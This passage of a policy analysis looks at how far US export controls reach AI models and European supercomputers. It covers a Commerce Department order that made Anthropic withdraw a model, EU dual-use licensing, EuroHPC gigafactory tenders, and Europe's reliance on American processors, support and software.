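The department's wide discretion let it issue the order quickly, but also left room for abuse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process based on a statute.

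European governments have a narrower power of the same kind. Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, a national authority can notify an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item, for instance because of a risk of military use in a country under an arms embargo. The French government, rather than the EU, would issue the notice to Mistral. The notice would cover exports from the EU, so Mistral's European customers could keep using the model.

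### What ownership would have added

If the American government had owned the computers that Anthropic trained on, it could have acted earlier. The Commerce Department stepped in three days after the model's release, when the public had already started using it. An owner can refuse computing time before training begins, so there is no finished model to misuse or steal.

An owner can also learn of a large training run months before release, because the operator sees who is using the processors, how many and for how long. But records of processor-hours would not have shown the flaw that worried Commerce, which was in Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval. If so, officials learned more about the model from voluntary testing than they could have from owning the processors,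 but the approval did not prevent the dispute over Amazon's findings.

Ownership is less of an advantage where proof is concerned. The Joint Undertaking can reject an applicant without proving a breach, but Commerce did not have to prove one either, because a finding of unacceptable risk was enough. The Commission must prove more when it acts under the AI Act.

An owner would probably not have acted faster. If EuroHPC's Governing Board needed 14 days' notice for a meeting, an invitation sent on 12 June would have led to a meeting on 26 June, when Lutnick was already easing his order.

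The owner of one cluster also could not have withdrawn the finished model from other companies' clouds. Anthropic had to obey the letter wherever its models ran, whereas a developer that loses access to a public supercomputer can take its files elsewhere. OpenAI does not depend on JUPITER, so the threat of losing time on it would not have influenced the company.

### European machines with American processors

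A decision in Washington cut off European users' access to Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else's. The American government also has some power over EuroHPC's own machines. For AI, JUPITER, DAEDALUS, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 use processors from NVIDIA, and LUMI uses processors from AMD, both American companies. Many developers on the NVIDIA machines also rely on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, designed for its own processors.

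Maintenance depends on both European and American companies. JUPITER's European suppliers also maintain it, but they need NVIDIA for replacement processors. The American company HPE built LUMI, and CSC accepted American export restrictions in its supply contracts.

To secure processors for the gigafactories, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm that would give consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware", according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The letters follow from the EU's trade deal with the United States. They could help if chips were scarce and the suppliers had to choose between customers, but not if the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement, because a company's promise to a customer does not override its own country's law. Having three suppliers gives consortia more choice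 of products, but the US government regulates all three.

EuroHPC JU's tender also calls for a gigafactory's core infrastructure to be "immune from extraterritorial interferences", especially from foreign laws. This is hard to reconcile with the consortium's duty to comply with American restrictions on its chips. American export law can still apply to a processor after its sale, so even a transfer to another company in the same European country may need a licence.

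The two requirements are compatible if immunity means keeping American authorities away from the site's data and controls, and most of the tender's detailed rules are about that. However, one of those rules protects data only from the demands of "ineligible" countries, and the tender lists the United States as eligible. If "ineligible" refers to that list, the rule would not cover American demands, and a consortium would have to rely on the broader language about foreign laws.

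### New deliveries, support and installed machines

Blocking new deliveries has ample precedent. In 2015 the American government refused Intel permission to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer then the fastest in the world. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department has since used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

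Allies cannot count on an exemption from American restrictions. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have capped chip exports to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Greece, Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before companies had to comply. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists a stricter worldwide licensing system as a possible replacement.

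The gigafactories would be most vulnerable after signing their contracts and before opening, when most of their processors have not yet arrived. A US export ban in 2027 could keep all 220,000 H100-equivalents of the first phase out of use, about three times as many as the public buyers could withhold even if they got the full 34% of computing time. Washington would have reasons not to impose one, since it would cost American companies billions in sales and push Europeans to look for other suppliers. A ban would also not affect the processors already installed in JUPITER.

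Commerce has also limited support for machines already in use. When it restricted NVIDIA's A100 and H100 processors in August 2022, NVIDIA warned investors that it might be unable to support existing A100 customers in China. That October, after further American rules, chip equipment makers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories. If support ended, a European operator would lose access to spare parts, software updates and the supplier's engineers.

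A supercomputer would deteriorate slowly without them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, and on the pessimistic assumption that every fault destroys a processor, JUPITER would lose about 2,200 of its 24,000 processors a year. A security hole that only the supplier could repair might force the operator to shut the machine down much sooner.

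The evidence is weakest for the remote disabling of installed processors. There is no public record of the American government or NVIDIA doing this to a foreign supercomputer. Tianhe-2 kept working after the 2015 refusal and remained the world's fastest machine until June 2016. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about possible back doors in its chips, and the company denied that they had any back door or kill switch. Outsiders cannot fully check this denial, and a future update could add a way to disable the chips. But Jülich's staff decide which updates to install and can keep the machine's control systems off the public internet.

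Anthropic's own staff withdrew the models under Lutnick's order, so the order is not a precedent for disabling chips. At a gigafactory, the closest equivalent would be an American cloud company running part of the site. If the company had reserved 24,000 of 40,000 processors, an order from Washington could make it cut off its customers there the same day, without any fault or hidden switch in the hardware. The consortium could eventually rent the processors to someone else, but the customers would already have lost their service.

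### How far European operation and software can help

The best protection against such an order is for a gigafactory to be run by its own staff in the EU. Commerce could not make them close an account as easily as it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. It could still threaten to stop supplies or support, and the operator might comply to protect its next delivery. European operation also does not protect the services that anchor customers run themselves.

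A European software stack, the software that manages the site and lets customers build and run models, would reduce the damage if American suppliers ended their support. The tender calls for one under European control, using open-source software where it performs well enough. Engineers can repair and adapt open-source software without its original supplier, and a stack that works with several kinds of processor makes it easier to change manufacturers.

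However, consortia have until the fourth year after opening to put the stack into operation, so a large gigafactory that opened in September 2028 might depend on foreign software until September 2032, a year before its contract with the public buyers ended. The stack would also need drivers, the programs through which other software controls a processor, and some of the driver code for NVIDIA's chips comes from NVIDIA.

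The tender is much less demanding on hardware. It only encourages bidders to consider European chips by phase 2, if they judge the chips mature and competitive enough. Its evaluation rewards the latest and most powerful processors, which favours NVIDIA and AMD. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) also funds research on European processors, but these are not yet a substitute. The French company SiPearl designed Rhea1 for a smaller section of JUPITER, but it is a general-purpose processor, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Even with entirely European software, a European operator would still need American export rules to allow the next delivery of the AI processors that fill most of JUPITER and will fill the gigafactories.
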